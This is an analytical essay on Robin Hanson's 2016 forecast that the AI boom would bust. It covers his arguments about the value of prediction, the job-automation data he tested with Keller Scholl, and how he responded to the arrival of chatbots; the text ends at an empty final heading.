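# Robin Hanson's 2016 prediction that the AI boom would bust

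## What Hanson predicted in December 2016, and why

In December 2016 the economist Robin Hanson published *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The boom had begun around 2012 with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. After some striking demonstrations of deep learning, attention, hiring and investment in AI had risen quickly. Hanson argued that the method was worth using mainly on rare, very large prediction problems. He concluded that it could not transform the world economy in two decades, and that a boom built on the hope that it would must soon bust. A bust here means a large and lasting fall in attention, hiring and investment, though Hanson set no numerical threshold.

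AI had gone through such falls before. In the mid-1970s the British and American governments cut their funding after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised, and in the late 1980s funding fell again when the market collapsed for expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written rules. Researchers call these periods of low funding, which last several years, "AI winters". Many people in the 2010s did not expect another. The consultancy Deloitte traced the revival to 2011, when IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and thought it safe to expect this "spring" to last.

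Around 1983 Hanson left a physics PhD at the University of Chicago for an AI job at Lockheed, and he worked in the field for nine years, through the boom of the 1980s. By 2016 he was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. His disillusion with AI research goes back at least to 1986, when he wrote a parable that he later reprinted in *This Time Isn't Different*. In it, a prospector finds a gold nugget, and the king sets up a gold centre full of theorists. They drive bulldozers around a field they chose because it was near the freeway, find nothing, and build demonstration hills stuffed with gold bars in sight of the castle. The king eventually cuts off all the money. Hanson adds in the postscript that there was gold in the hills, so even then he did not take a funding collapse as proof that the technology was worthless.

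### Why exponential progress might displace workers slowly

*This Time Isn't Different*, from about November 2014, was Hanson's response to a recent newspaper column, David Brooks's *Our machine masters* (2014). The column relayed the technology writer Kevin Kelly's view that cheap parallel computing, large data sets and better algorithms had finally brought the age of AI. Hanson replied that most of the earlier booms had also had cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data, yet machines had kept displacing workers at a slow, steady rate.

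He offered a simple model to explain why. In it, each job has a threshold, the level of ability at which a machine can replace the person doing it. If these thresholds are spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), exponential progress in machines produces only a slow, steady loss of jobs.

Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Take 100 kinds of job, each with the same number of workers. The least demanding needs machines only slightly better than today's, the most demanding needs machines 10²⁰ times better, and five kinds of job fall within each factor of ten. Let machine ability double every two years, so that it grows tenfold about every 6.6 years. After twenty years machines are roughly 1,000 times better and have displaced 15 of the 100 kinds. After forty years they are a million times better and have displaced 30. In symbols,

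share displaced = log₁₀(improvement) ÷ 20,

and since the improvement is exponential in time, its logarithm is a straight line. On these numbers the last job goes after about 130 years.

The result depends on the even spread. Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 kinds of job need machines between one million and ten million times better than today's, while the other 40 are spread evenly over the rest of the range. If machines improve as before, they displace about 13 kinds of job in the first forty years, which is slower than in the even case, and 60 in the next seven. An economist looking back from year 39 would have seen decades of slow, regular change and no warning of the sudden increase.

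Hanson had considered this possibility in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015), his review of *Rise of the Robots* by the software engineer Martin Ford. Ford had warned that falling hardware prices might bring computers to a point where many jobs become automatable at once. Hanson replied that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate of job displacement had held fairly steady. That suggested that displaceable jobs were spread evenly, and he saw no particular reason to expect "a big clump of displaceable jobs" just ahead. This seems a reasonable default assumption, but the steady rate can only show that there was no large clump among the jobs already automated. It is much weaker evidence about the jobs that remain, particularly if a new method automates a skill that many of them share.

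The model also depends on a steady pace of progress. If ability in the example grew tenfold every year, five kinds of jobs would be automated each year, and all 100 within twenty years, even with the jobs spread evenly. Hanson estimated the pace from an informal survey in which he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, many subfields would need two to four centuries to reach human level. Hanson conceded that the survey was small and might be misleading.

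### Pipes, and where the value of prediction lies

The 2016 post, *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, makes a different argument, about the kinds of problem for which deep learning is profitable. It opens with the example of pipes. An innovation that makes every sort of pipe cheaper could be very valuable, and most of the gain would come from small pipes, which account for most of the value of pipes. An innovation that helps only the very largest pipes makes for better demonstrations and more press coverage, but it probably brings a smaller total gain.

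Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on pipes, $90 billion on small ones and $10 billion on the very largest (these figures are also invented). A technique that cuts the cost of every pipe by 20 percent would save $20 billion. One that halves the cost of only the largest pipes would save $5 billion, and even making those pipes free would save only $10 billion.

Hanson saw machine learning as a tool that firms use to predict things from data, and he thought prediction problems, like pipes, come in different sizes. His evidence that most of them are small started with a tweet, his most widely shared up to then. In it he repeated a computer scientist's remark that most firms that think they want advanced AI really need only linear regression on cleaned-up data. Linear regression is the standard elementary method of statistical prediction. It estimates an outcome, such as next week's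 sales, as a weighted sum of a few known quantities, such as price and temperature. Hanson reported almost universal agreement from people who saw such projects from the inside.

He then explained why a better algorithm would not change much for the typical firm. Most firms already have piles of data they barely use. Often the data are in the wrong form, or a better prediction would not much improve the decision it informs. Using the prediction may also require reorganising the business. Different parts of an organisation each hold some of the data and do not want to give up control of it, and the staff may lack the skill to clean, merge and analyse it. Deep learning removes none of these obstacles, and it needs more data and more specialised people than older methods. So it does best on the few problems where data are plentiful and a better prediction is worth a lot.

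This is plausible, but Hanson's evidence for it is thin. He cited one unnamed expert and the agreement of people who chose to respond to a tweet. He did not count projects or estimate how the value of prediction divides between large and small problems. His analogy also relies on pipes being used only as they are today. He grants in a parenthesis that an innovation in all pipes might be worth far more than everything now spent on pipes, presumably because people would find new uses for cheap ones, but he does not ask whether people might also find new uses for big pipes if only those became cheap enough.

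Hanson thought fashion made things worse. In ordinary times some firms adopt a new technology too early and others too late, and there is no strong reason to expect large errors on average. In a boom, the errors tend toward adopting too early. Managers who do not understand deep learning tell their subordinates to find a use for it, and the subordinates comply, or appear to, partly because it makes them look skilled. The firm ends up using an expensive method on a small problem that does not suit it. In the pipe example, suppose builders also use the big-pipe technique on $9 billion worth of small pipes and pay 60 percent extra to do so. They waste $5.4 billion, which is more than the technique saves on the large pipes. Hanson thought the losses from overusing deep learning could likewise outweigh the gains from its few big applications, but he declined to say whether they did.

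### The 47 percent, and what it would have looked like

Hanson was disputing a much larger claim, that deep learning was the start of changes that would soon transform the whole economy. As an example of this claim, he quoted Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk of computerisation, "perhaps over the next decade or two".

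With a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then took nine ratings of every occupation from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupational features. The ratings cover things like finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, which they regarded as bottlenecks for machines. They trained a statistical classifier to relate the ratings to the hand labels, then used it to estimate a probability of computerisation for all 702 occupations in the study. They counted occupations scoring above 0.7 as high risk, and these accounted for 47 percent of US jobs.

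Hanson had already attacked the estimate in his review of Ford's book. He wrote that the number came mainly from the hand labels, for which Frey and Osborne gave almost no justification. *Behind the headline number*, a 2019 paper by the economists Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland, supports his main point, though it counts 37 occupations labelled automatable where Hanson counted 30. The 37 include accountants and auditors, even though the official task list for that occupation includes interviewing staff and interpreting how an organisation is doing. The estimate also depends heavily on the cut-off for high risk. By their calculation, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the share of jobs at high risk from 48 to 64 percent, and raising it to 0.9 reduces the share to 31 percent. Between 2013 and 2018, employment grew by about 7 percent in the supposedly high-risk occupations and 11 percent in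 the others. Five years is a short part of a forecast that covers a decade or two, but this does not look like the start of a collapse.

It is fair to ask whether Frey and Osborne had forecast anything. Their paper states that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and in a later article, *Automation and the future of work* (2018), they insisted that the study "wasn't even a prediction". They had measured which jobs machines could technically do, and wages, regulation and public resistance would settle the rest. Yet Frey and Osborne also wrote in 2013 that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". Hanson was not inventing an opponent. (With the researcher Keller Scholl he later tested the idea of an automation revolution against US job data.)

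In the 2016 post, Hanson took the 47 percent at face value and asked what the world would look like if it were coming true. A change that big would create value equal to a substantial fraction of the world economy. The industry supplying it would take in a similar fraction of world income, so it would have to grow enormously in a short time. If that growth was beginning in 2016, some of it should already have been visible. Firms would be doing more prediction, and their attempts would be succeeding at an "awe-inspiring rate". They would be earning large new revenues across a very wide range of fields. In a sentence he marked as a later addition, he wrote that the prospect should also be raising stock values in the area far more than it had.

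Practitioners told him nearly the opposite. They said that in the areas that held most of the value of prediction, most attempts to use the new methods produced less net value than the old methods would have. They blamed an obsession with showing off the new tools, which had drawn effort away from deciding what to predict and cleaning the data.

A technology can create much more value than its sellers collect, because competition pushes prices down and customers keep the difference. A small prediction industry would therefore not quite rule out a large effect, which makes this the weakest step in the argument. The test of success rates is stronger because it does not have this problem, though again Hanson had only hearsay as evidence.

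Hanson had bet on related indicators the year before. In the 2015 review, he disclosed a $1,000 bet, at 20 to 1, that computer and electronics hardware would not exceed 5 percent of US GDP by 2025. He used hardware as an indicator because he expected that much better software would raise demand for machines to run it. He had bet another $1,200, at 12 to 1, that labour's share of US income would not drop below 40 percent by the same year.

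### Ten more jobs as big as driving

Hanson allowed for exceptions but named only one, self-driving cars, where data were plentiful and the potential gains were large enough to justify the most advanced methods. But even if self-driving vehicles displaced most drivers within a few decades, he wrote, that would be within the historical range of job automation. Automation would clearly exceed that range only if another ten jobs as big as driving were automated in the same period, and even that would not amount to half of all jobs in two decades.

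He gave no figures, but we can check the claim roughly. US employment in 2010 was about 143 million, according to the official data that Frey and Osborne used. Half of that is 71.5 million, so eleven jobs of equal size would reach half only if each employed 6.5 million people. For the arithmetic, we can assume that driving employs 4 million people and that "a few decades" means 30 years. For historical comparison, Osborne and Frey note that farming employed over 40 percent of the US workforce in 1900 and less than 2 percent by 2018.

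| Case | Jobs lost | Period | Share of all jobs, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 4 million | 30 years | 0.1% |
| Farm work, 1900 to 2018 | about 38% of the workforce | 118 years | 0.3% |
| Driving and ten more jobs as big | 44 million | 30 years | 1.0% |
| Half of all jobs | 71.5 million | 20 years | 2.5% |

Driving jobs would disappear more slowly than farm jobs did over their long decline. Eleven losses of that size together would proceed at about three times the farm rate, and losing half of all jobs in two decades would proceed at about eight times that rate. The farm rate is an average, and some decades were faster, so the upper end of the historical range is imprecise, but Hanson's ordering holds for any reasonable choice of numbers. By this standard, self-driving cars could succeed completely and transform a large industry without counting against his prediction.

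### A conditional forecast

*This AI Boom Will Also Bust* ends with a narrower prediction than its title suggests. Hanson wrote that the boom must soon bust to the extent that it rested on grand hopes of remaking the economy. Investment that rested on a few large and profitable applications could continue. Applying the forecast requires knowing how much of the money in AI in 2016 was there because of the grand hopes, which Hanson did not try to estimate. He also did not specify how soon the bust would come. The only time span in the conclusion is the two decades he allowed for the technology to remake the world economy, which run to 2036.

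So in the post Hanson made a fairly firm claim about jobs and output and a conditional one about investment. He did not predict that deep learning would stop improving. He expected slow progress towards human-level AI, as the survey in his 2015 review shows, but his argument about pipes does not depend on that, because deep learning could keep getting better at large problems for years and still do little for the small ones.

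The word "also" in the title implies an argument from history, but the post hardly contains one. Hanson believed, and had written in 2014, that such booms recur every few decades. But the only history he uses in the 2016 post is the record of job automation, and he says almost nothing about the AI booms that had ended in winters. His argument depends on where the value of prediction lies, and if he was wrong about that, it fails regardless of the earlier busts.

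### First responses

Some early readers recognised their own work in it. One had spent that summer building neural networks and reported that nearly all the time went on finding good training data, and that with good data the older method would have worked just as well, and faster. Others in the industry had similar complaints. O'Reilly's *The dirty secret of machine learning* quotes a practitioner who thought that simple regression would solve a great many problems and that very few companies did even that. The practitioner also worried that overinvestment in things that then under-deliver would put people off the whole field.

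When the technology site TechSpot reprinted *This AI boom will also bust*, a reader complained that AI is not simply a fancy way to predict things. Another replied that Hanson was writing about firms using AI to predict trends, which was where the big money was at the time. That defence is fair to the text, but it narrows the forecast, because an argument about business prediction applies less well to AI that does something else.

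The most useful question came from a reader who asked whether deep learning would bust at all, or whether more general systems, designed to need less supervision and data, would replace it first. Hanson thought deep learning was limited to large problems because it needed plentiful data and skilled staff. A system that a small firm could use without much of either could be applied to the many small problems where, by his account, most of the value was.

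## The test against US job data, 2019 to 2020

In 2016 Hanson had only hearsay about how firms' AI projects were going. Three years later, he and Keller Scholl, then at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, used data to study a broader question, how automated nearly every kind of US job had been over the previous two decades. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson 2019) reported "no evidence yet of a revolution in the patterns or quantity of automation".

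In October 2019 a debate moderator told twelve Democratic presidential candidates that automation could take about a quarter of American jobs within ten years, and six of them addressed the concern. Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Automation* that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends. If an automation revolution had begun around 2013, the average level of job automation should have started to rise unusually fast. The kinds of jobs that machines took over should also have changed, since a new technology is good at different things. And if the warnings about workers were right, pay or employment should have suffered wherever automation increased.

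The data came from O\*NET, the Labor Department's database. Hanson told AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, that people had rated each job at various times on a five-point scale of how automated it was (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*). He and Scholl had 1,505 ratings of 832 types of job from 1999 to 2019, an average of fewer than two per job. They tried to predict the ratings from each job's pay, its number of workers, two existing scores of vulnerability to future automation, and 251 other O\*NET features.

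### Which jobs machines had taken over

Pay, employment and the vulnerability scores together gave an R² of about 0.15, and the 25 best O\*NET features gave about 0.55. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that a model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (variance of the model's errors ÷ variance of the ratings).

If the ratings have a standard deviation of one point, someone who guesses the average for every job will typically be off by one point. Predictions with an R² of 0.15 are still typically off by 0.92 points (the square root of 0.85), while those with an R² of 0.55 are off by 0.67.

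Picking the best 25 of 251 features always makes a model seem to fit somewhat better than it does, because some features fit by luck, but luck cannot explain a figure this high. If all 251 features were noise, using them all on 1,505 independent ratings would give an R² of about 0.17 on average. Counting each job only once, to allow for repeat ratings of the same job, would raise that to about 0.30.

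The strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, and another was the importance of repeating the same tasks. Both have more to do with machinery such as a bottling line than with deep learning, and Scholl and Hanson read them as signs of traditional mechanisation. The vulnerability scores did predict past automation when used without the 25 features, so the expert judgments behind them had some basis. But the scores added almost nothing once the model included those features.

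This is partly circular, because if a machine sets the pace of a job, the job is already partly automated. The feature therefore describes automation at least as much as it explains it. Hanson himself argued, in another Overcoming Bias post, that automating one task makes neighbouring tasks easier to automate, because the surroundings become more controlled and the information more standardised. He compared this to colonising land next to existing settlements.

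The best predictive model did not change between 1999 and 2019, and Hanson relied most on this result. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because a job's rating reflects all of its automation, old and new. If AI had been taking over an entirely new set of jobs since 2012 and made up 5% of all automation by 2019, the other 95% would still follow the old pattern, and the best predictors would hardly change. Hanson told AI Impacts that most automation "has nothing to do with AI research", and he wished for a way to separate AI from other automation in the data.

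The study is evidence against a steady revolution that was already well under way, but it provides very little evidence about one that starts small and accelerates. If machines had been taking over jobs at a steady rate since 2013, on course to reach 47 percent by 2033, they would have taken over about 14 percent by 2019, and that would almost certainly have shown up in a survey of nearly all job types. If the share instead doubled every two years to reach 47 percent in 2033, it would have been about 0.4 percent in 2019.

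### A flat average that may not be flat

Scholl and Hanson also found no significant change in the average automation rating. But over the same period, jobs gained more of the features associated with automation, enough to raise the expected rating by about a third of a standard deviation. On a bell curve, a shift that size would move a job from the middle of the ranking to about the 63rd percentile.

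The features associated with automation became more common, and their relation to the ratings stayed the same, so the ratings should have gone up. Since they did not, a job with a given set of features must have been getting a lower score in 2019 than in 1999. The obvious explanation is that people's standard for "highly automated" had risen. A clerk's job that used a spreadsheet and a networked printer might have seemed highly automated in 1999 and ordinary twenty years later. Scholl and Hanson acknowledged that if the raters' standards had drifted, automation "may have increased greatly during this period".

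I would therefore not lean on the flat average at all.

Drift in standards matters less for the finding about which jobs are automated, because a general tightening would lower every job's score without changing the ranking.

### Pay and employment

When a job became more automated, its pay and employment did not change on average. Scholl and Hanson tested six terms, and the only significant one linked increased automation to rising employment. That result deserves little weight, because six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

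They also found that pay and employment tended to move together. This happens when employers want more or fewer of a kind of worker, whereas if more people want the job, employment goes up and pay goes down. So most changes in these labour markets seemed to start with employers' demand for workers. These changes were milder where automation had increased.

The sparse ratings are a bigger problem here than elsewhere. Measuring a change in automation requires at least two ratings of the same job. With 1,505 ratings of 832 jobs, there can be at most 673 such changes, and each is the difference between two rough judgements, possibly by different people. This noise pushes an estimated effect towards zero. If half the variation in the measured changes were noise, the estimated effect on pay would be about half its true size.

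Scholl and Hanson nonetheless conclude in their abstract that "workers have little to fear if such a revolution does come". This goes well beyond their evidence, because by their own account the data contain no revolution and can only show what happened to workers when automation was gradual. Workers who can find other jobs when automation spreads slowly may not be able to when many occupations cut staff at once.

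An average over all jobs can also hide losses in some of them. Aaronson and Phelan (2020), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, found that automation of low-wage work had accelerated since the financial crisis and had reduced employment in routine jobs, both manual and cognitive. Demand for jobs that involve dealing with people rose alongside it. When *Economics Letters* published a shortened version of his study in 2020, Hanson wrote in the Overcoming Bias post *No Recent Automation Revolution* that there might be effects in narrow categories, such as jobs that use robots, but that none were visible overall.

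In May 2025 Hanson added a sentence to that post saying Scholl had told him that five more years of data did not change the results much. The newer data matter because the original data ended before large language models were in wide use, but Hanson gave no figures. At the old rate of about 75 ratings a year, five years would add roughly 380, and perhaps 150 of those would date from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That is a small sample for detecting the effects of chatbots on 832 kinds of job.

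### The occupations that were supposed to go first

Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics avoided the problem of drifting ratings by counting jobs. In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), he looked up how employment had changed in the occupations that well-known works on automation had used as examples. He separated those exposed mainly to newer AI and robots from those that earlier computing had also affected.

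| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 | Projected change, 2019–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +10.1% | +6.6% | +3.7% |
| Examples exposed mainly to newer AI and robots | +8.7% | +13.9% | +5.8% |
| Examples also exposed to older computing | +7.1% | +2.7% | −1.8% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% | +20.0% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% | +1.5% |
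| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% | −2.0% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% | −9.4% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% | −14.2% |

The jobs most clearly exposed to the new technology grew about twice as fast as total employment. The large declines mostly had other causes. The bureau's researchers attributed the fall in programmers mainly to offshoring, and the fall in telemarketers mainly to do-not-call registries and caller ID. Radiologists were another common example of workers at risk from AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, thought their job prospects over the next five to ten years were quite poor. The number of US radiologists treating patients rose from 36,493 that year to 37,068 in 2019.

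Handel also worked out how unusual a 47 percent loss would be. An occupation that shrinks by about a quarter each decade loses 44 percent of its jobs in twenty years. Only 9 percent of all jobs were in occupations that shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018. Occupations that lost more than 45 percent of their jobs lost 4.4 million in total, equal to 3.8 percent of US employment in 1999.

This is better evidence than the O\*NET ratings that no wave of job losses had begun by 2018. It does not show that machines were doing little of the work, since demand can grow faster than automation removes tasks. For example, translation software may have improved enormously while globalisation created even more to translate. The projections to 2029 deserve less trust than the record of past employment. The bureau's earlier projections had done well for the whole group, but it had expected programmer jobs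 to fall by 3 percent and they fell by 41 percent. Handel's article appeared four months before ChatGPT, and it describes AI-written code as often failing or needing human correction, which limited its use. That description was fair in 2022 but is now badly out of date.

### The forecasts of 2019

In the AI Impacts interview, recorded in September 2019 while the jobs study was in progress, Hanson said human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. Much of his case rested on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much it depends on a few big jumps. If human-level AI needs a single breakthrough that could come at any time and will take two centuries on average, there is a half-percent chance of it next year, which Hanson agreed would be high enough to justify preparing. But if it needs many small advances, the date might vary by only about 10 percent around the average, and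 people would see it coming.

He thought past progress had come mostly from small advances. Citations to research papers are not concentrated in a few giant discoveries, and the speed of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly. He conceded that AlphaGo, the program from Google-owned DeepMind that had mastered the board game Go, was a jump, but no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

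When asked about forecasts based on growing computing power, Hanson replied that machines had long ago passed the computing power of a cockroach's brain but still could not do everything a cockroach does. He acknowledged that someone would see this differently if they believed existing machine-learning systems could do almost anything given enough size and data. This was the main point of disagreement, because smooth progress implies a late date only if we already know that there is a long way to go. Hanson based that view mainly on experienced researchers' sense of how many problems remained.

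He also proposed using the job data as a warning system. If someone kept updating the O\*NET series, a change in which jobs were automated, or in what happened to their workers, would show that AI was having an unusual effect. He said this would help people tell when to prepare for disruption in labour markets, but would not track the extreme risks. Even for labour markets, the warning would be slow. At 75 ratings a year, each of the 832 jobs gets a new rating about every eleven years. Firms would also have to adopt a new system and reorganise work around it before raters could notice a change.

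Hanson's other forecast that autumn, if it was one, was much easier to check. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technologies, asked speakers at its November meeting for questions about the coming year. *Foresight 2020*, a list on the forecasting site Metaculus, includes Hanson's: by 2 November 2020, DeepMind "will employ less than 80% of the number of employees today". Peter McCluskey reported this as Hanson's prediction in *Another AI Winter?* (2019), on the blog Bayesian Investor. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, Hanson objected that he had only offered a topic for others to forecast. He said he had chosen it because it could be checked within a year and bore on the rest of his talk. McCluskey thought Hanson had implied at least a 50 percent chance but could not recall him clearly saying so, so it seems fair to take Hanson at his word.

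The cut almost certainly did not happen. DeepMind's accounts do not give its number of employees, as FutureSearch points out, so the exact change is unknown. But The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* put the staff at around 1,000 when the company filed its accounts for 2019, and Analytics India Magazine reported over 1,000 after the 2020 results. A fall to 1,000 would be a cut of more than 20 percent only if DeepMind had employed more than 1,250 people in November 2019, and one commenter at the time assumed about 850. Its staff costs also rose slightly, from £467 million in 2019 to £473 million in 2020, and had passed £1 billion by 2024.

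McCluskey agreed with part of Hanson's diagnosis. He expected that many companies were "cluelessly looking into using AI" where simple statistics would do, and guessed that this small bubble had already peaked. But he doubted that a bust among these companies would reach the leading laboratories, and he predicted slower growth at DeepMind, not a decline. Microsoft's recent $1 billion investment in OpenAI did not fit any pattern he knew. He gave a 10 percent chance that AI as a whole would clearly decline over the next five years or so, a 50 percent chance that the answer would be ambiguous, and a 40 percent chance that it would clearly not decline, which looks closest to what happened.

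He was also willing to bet that AI researchers would spend more on computing in 2024 than in 2019. He would have won easily, since by 2024 the leading companies were buying chips and building data centres for large language models on a scale nobody had attempted in 2019. McCluskey had not foreseen such growth. He thought the rise in computing use over the previous seven years was "obviously unsustainable", and that this almost guaranteed slower progress in AI over the next few years.

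## What Hanson said when chatbots arrived, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text and can then converse, write and program. A small firm could use it by typing a request, without collecting data or hiring specialists, which challenged Hanson's 2016 argument that deep learning was worth using mainly on big problems. But over the next two years Hanson mostly defended his outlook with a different argument, that people had often wrongly expected machines to take everyone's job.

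### A boom past its peak

Hanson had set out this history in the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast interview from 24 November 2022, six days before ChatGPT's release. He said that booms of interest and concern about AI had come roughly every 30 years, and that the world was now "toward the tail end" of the 2010s boom, or at least past its peak. The host, Gus Docker, suggested that another bust might therefore be coming, with less interest, less funding and fewer papers. Hanson did not object, and added only that a lot of work had gone on even at the low points.

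That came close to repeating the 2016 forecast, and it was very badly timed, because ChatGPT set off a new rush of investment. Hanson did not repeat the forecast in his main statement after the release, a post of 3 March 2023 on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that bursts of anxiety about automation had come about every three decades since at least the 1930s. Each time, he said, machines had been shown doing impressive new things, and many people had been badly wrong in fearing that machines would soon take over all human labour.

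In the post, Hanson was answering people who thought OpenAI had been reckless to release a model that might have killed everyone, and who wanted regulators to slow AI down. So he kept the historical argument but left out the forecast of a bust and didn't mention investors pulling out. The omission may reflect what people were asking him. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, his own list of media appearances, has 16 entries on AI risk for April and May 2023 alone.

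### Whether the scares came every thirty years

Hanson's list of past booms changed. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that earlier booms had come in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. In 2022 he listed the 1910s, the 1930s, the 1960s, the 1980s and 90s, and the 2010s, plus a scare in the 1820s about the machines of the industrial revolution. The 2019 list omits the 1980s, even though that decade's boom had drawn him to Silicon Valley as a young man.

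The 1960s scare is easy to confirm, though The American Interest traces it to 1950, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of unemployment that would make the Depression look like "a pleasant joke". In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 1964 a group of 35 activists, intellectuals and technologists told President Johnson that a growing number of people had no place in the labour force, and called for a guaranteed income. A national commission disagreed in 1966, having surveyed the 36 largest industries and found that 16 were unlikely to see any automation in the next decade. Unemployment fell to 3.4 percent during the Vietnam War, and the debate stopped almost at once.

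After that, the thirty-year pattern is harder to find. Pessimists Archive, which collects old fears about new technology, describes worry about computers and jobs in the 1970s, when the British prime minister James Callaghan asked a think tank to look into it. In the 1980s the *New York Times* ran an article called "A Robot is After your Job". With the dot-com boom, that makes an episode in every decade from the 1960s to the 1990s. The thirty-year spacing seems to come partly from Hanson's choice of which episodes to count.

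The people who wrote to Johnson in the 1960s were reacting mainly to economic statistics, which showed three years of fast productivity growth alongside persistent unemployment. The decade also had some good demonstrations, including a robot that poured a can of beer on *The Tonight Show*, but these were not the main cause of their alarm. When automation did begin to hurt American factory workers, after the recession of 1973–74, there was no longer much debate about it. This fits Hanson's view that public alarm is a poor guide to automation. It also means that a decade without much alarm doesn't prove that automation is having little effect.

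His lists also mix fears about jobs with swings in AI funding. Nobody was investing in AI in the 1930s, so that episode can only be evidence about fears for jobs. A forecast that AI funding will collapse has to rest on earlier funding collapses, and the well-known ones came in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s.

### How much a run of failures proves

Two cases are not many. Alexander (2017), in *Heuristics Work Until They Don’t*, made this point about AI researchers, without mentioning Hanson. The researchers had told him that the AI winters had taught their field never to expect progress as fast as people hoped, and that the fast progress of the 2010s had therefore caught them out. Suppose each era of AI is equally likely to exceed, meet or miss expectations. The chance that two eras in a row both exceed them or both miss them is

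2 × (1/3 × 1/3) = 2/9, or about 22 percent.

The chance of two misses in particular is 11 percent. Luck could easily produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence for a rule.

Alexander's second calculation is kinder to Hanson. It starts with a 50 percent chance that researchers' expectations are unbiased, a 25 percent chance that they are much too optimistic, and a 25 percent chance that they are much too pessimistic. Progress falls short of expectations 80 percent of the time if researchers are too optimistic, a third of the time if they are unbiased, and 10 percent of the time if they are too pessimistic. Each disappointing era makes the optimistic case more likely. Alexander stopped after two, but the same method works for longer records:

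| Disappointing eras so far | Chance that the next one disappoints |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 5 | 79% |

Alexander stressed that the numbers were invented, and that two disappointments still left a one-in-three chance of a surprise. Even so, they make a third disappointment twice as likely as a surprise. Hanson's 2022 list has five episodes before the 2010s, which would raise the chance of another disappointment to 79 percent. The model caps that chance at 80 percent, even for a field that is always too optimistic.

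Hanson had reached nearly the same number himself. He told the Future of Life Institute that if people had made the same sort of forecast five times and been wrong each time, the chance that it was right this time was perhaps no more than one in five. He granted that this could still be high enough to deserve attention. Elsewhere in the interview he put the chance of very fast AI progress at more than one in a thousand, but was not sure how much more. Those two limits differ by a factor of 200, so he clearly did not consider the question settled by the history of past booms.

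Another problem with counting failed alarms is that the prediction that machines will take over all human labour can come true only once, and when it does, every earlier alarm will have been false. People would therefore see an unbroken run of failures whether the event was one year or three centuries away. That run is a reason to think any given alarm is probably false, but it doesn't help people identify the one that is right.

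Hanson's best reply would be that the slow, steady displacement of workers, which he had described in 2014 in a passage reprinted in *We Remain A Very Long Way*, mattered more to his case, which never depended on counting booms. If hardware doubled in power every two years, the rough pace he used in the 2022 interview, it became about 34 billion times more powerful over 70 years of computing. Yet most of the world's income still went to human workers. Anyone who expects the next thousandfold improvement to change this needs to explain why the earlier ones did not.

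This is a much stronger argument than the one from two AI winters, but it shares the weakness of his order-of-magnitude model, which cannot rule out that a large cluster of jobs is close to being automated. It also supports only his claim about jobs. Investors can fund a technology for decades while it displaces workers slowly, as they did with computers, so a steady record of displacement is no reason to expect a bust.

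### What he expected instead

Hanson accepted that AI could transform the economy. In the March 2023 post, he expected a transition to begin, probably in the next few centuries, and to last about a decade. The world economy now doubles roughly every 15 years, growing just under 5 percent a year. After the transition, it might double every few months. Doubling every three months would make it 16 times larger in a year. He thought the most likely cause was an economy dominated by AI, perhaps as computer emulations of human brains, the subject of his book *The Age of Em*.

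He doubted that this was close, or that one system could bring it about alone. He was arguing against the fear, often called "foom", that a single AI system will improve itself so quickly that it goes from insignificance to more power than the rest of the world combined. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an interview from the same month, Hanania reports that Hanson put the chance of a fast takeoff that ends the world at less than 1 percent. Hanson argued that single innovations had usually made a modest difference to one region or industry. He also said that nearly all useful computer systems were specialised tools, not agents with general goals.

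Hanson found the new chatbots impressive but thought they were especially unlike the self-improving agents that people feared. Four days after the March post, he added a note about the claim that, with enough data and hardware, a model trained to predict text could match or beat human performance. He did not dispute the claim, but answered that this would not be enough for foom, because the system would also have to be very good at designing and testing new kinds of AI. This leaves a large gap in his case, because if a text predictor can match people at most tasks, it can do most of their jobs whether or not it ever improves itself, and "the next few centuries" looks far too slow.

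In another post in 2023, Hanson granted that machines might displace most workers fairly suddenly and without much warning. He proposed that workers insure themselves by buying assets that would pay out only if, for example, labour force participation fell from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in under ten years. The prices of these assets would also give a forecast. If a fund share costs $100, and the right to receive it only in that event costs $2, investors put the chance at roughly 2 percent. Hanson was fairly sure that most investors thought the event very unlikely, which would keep the insurance cheap.

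### The signs he was watching for

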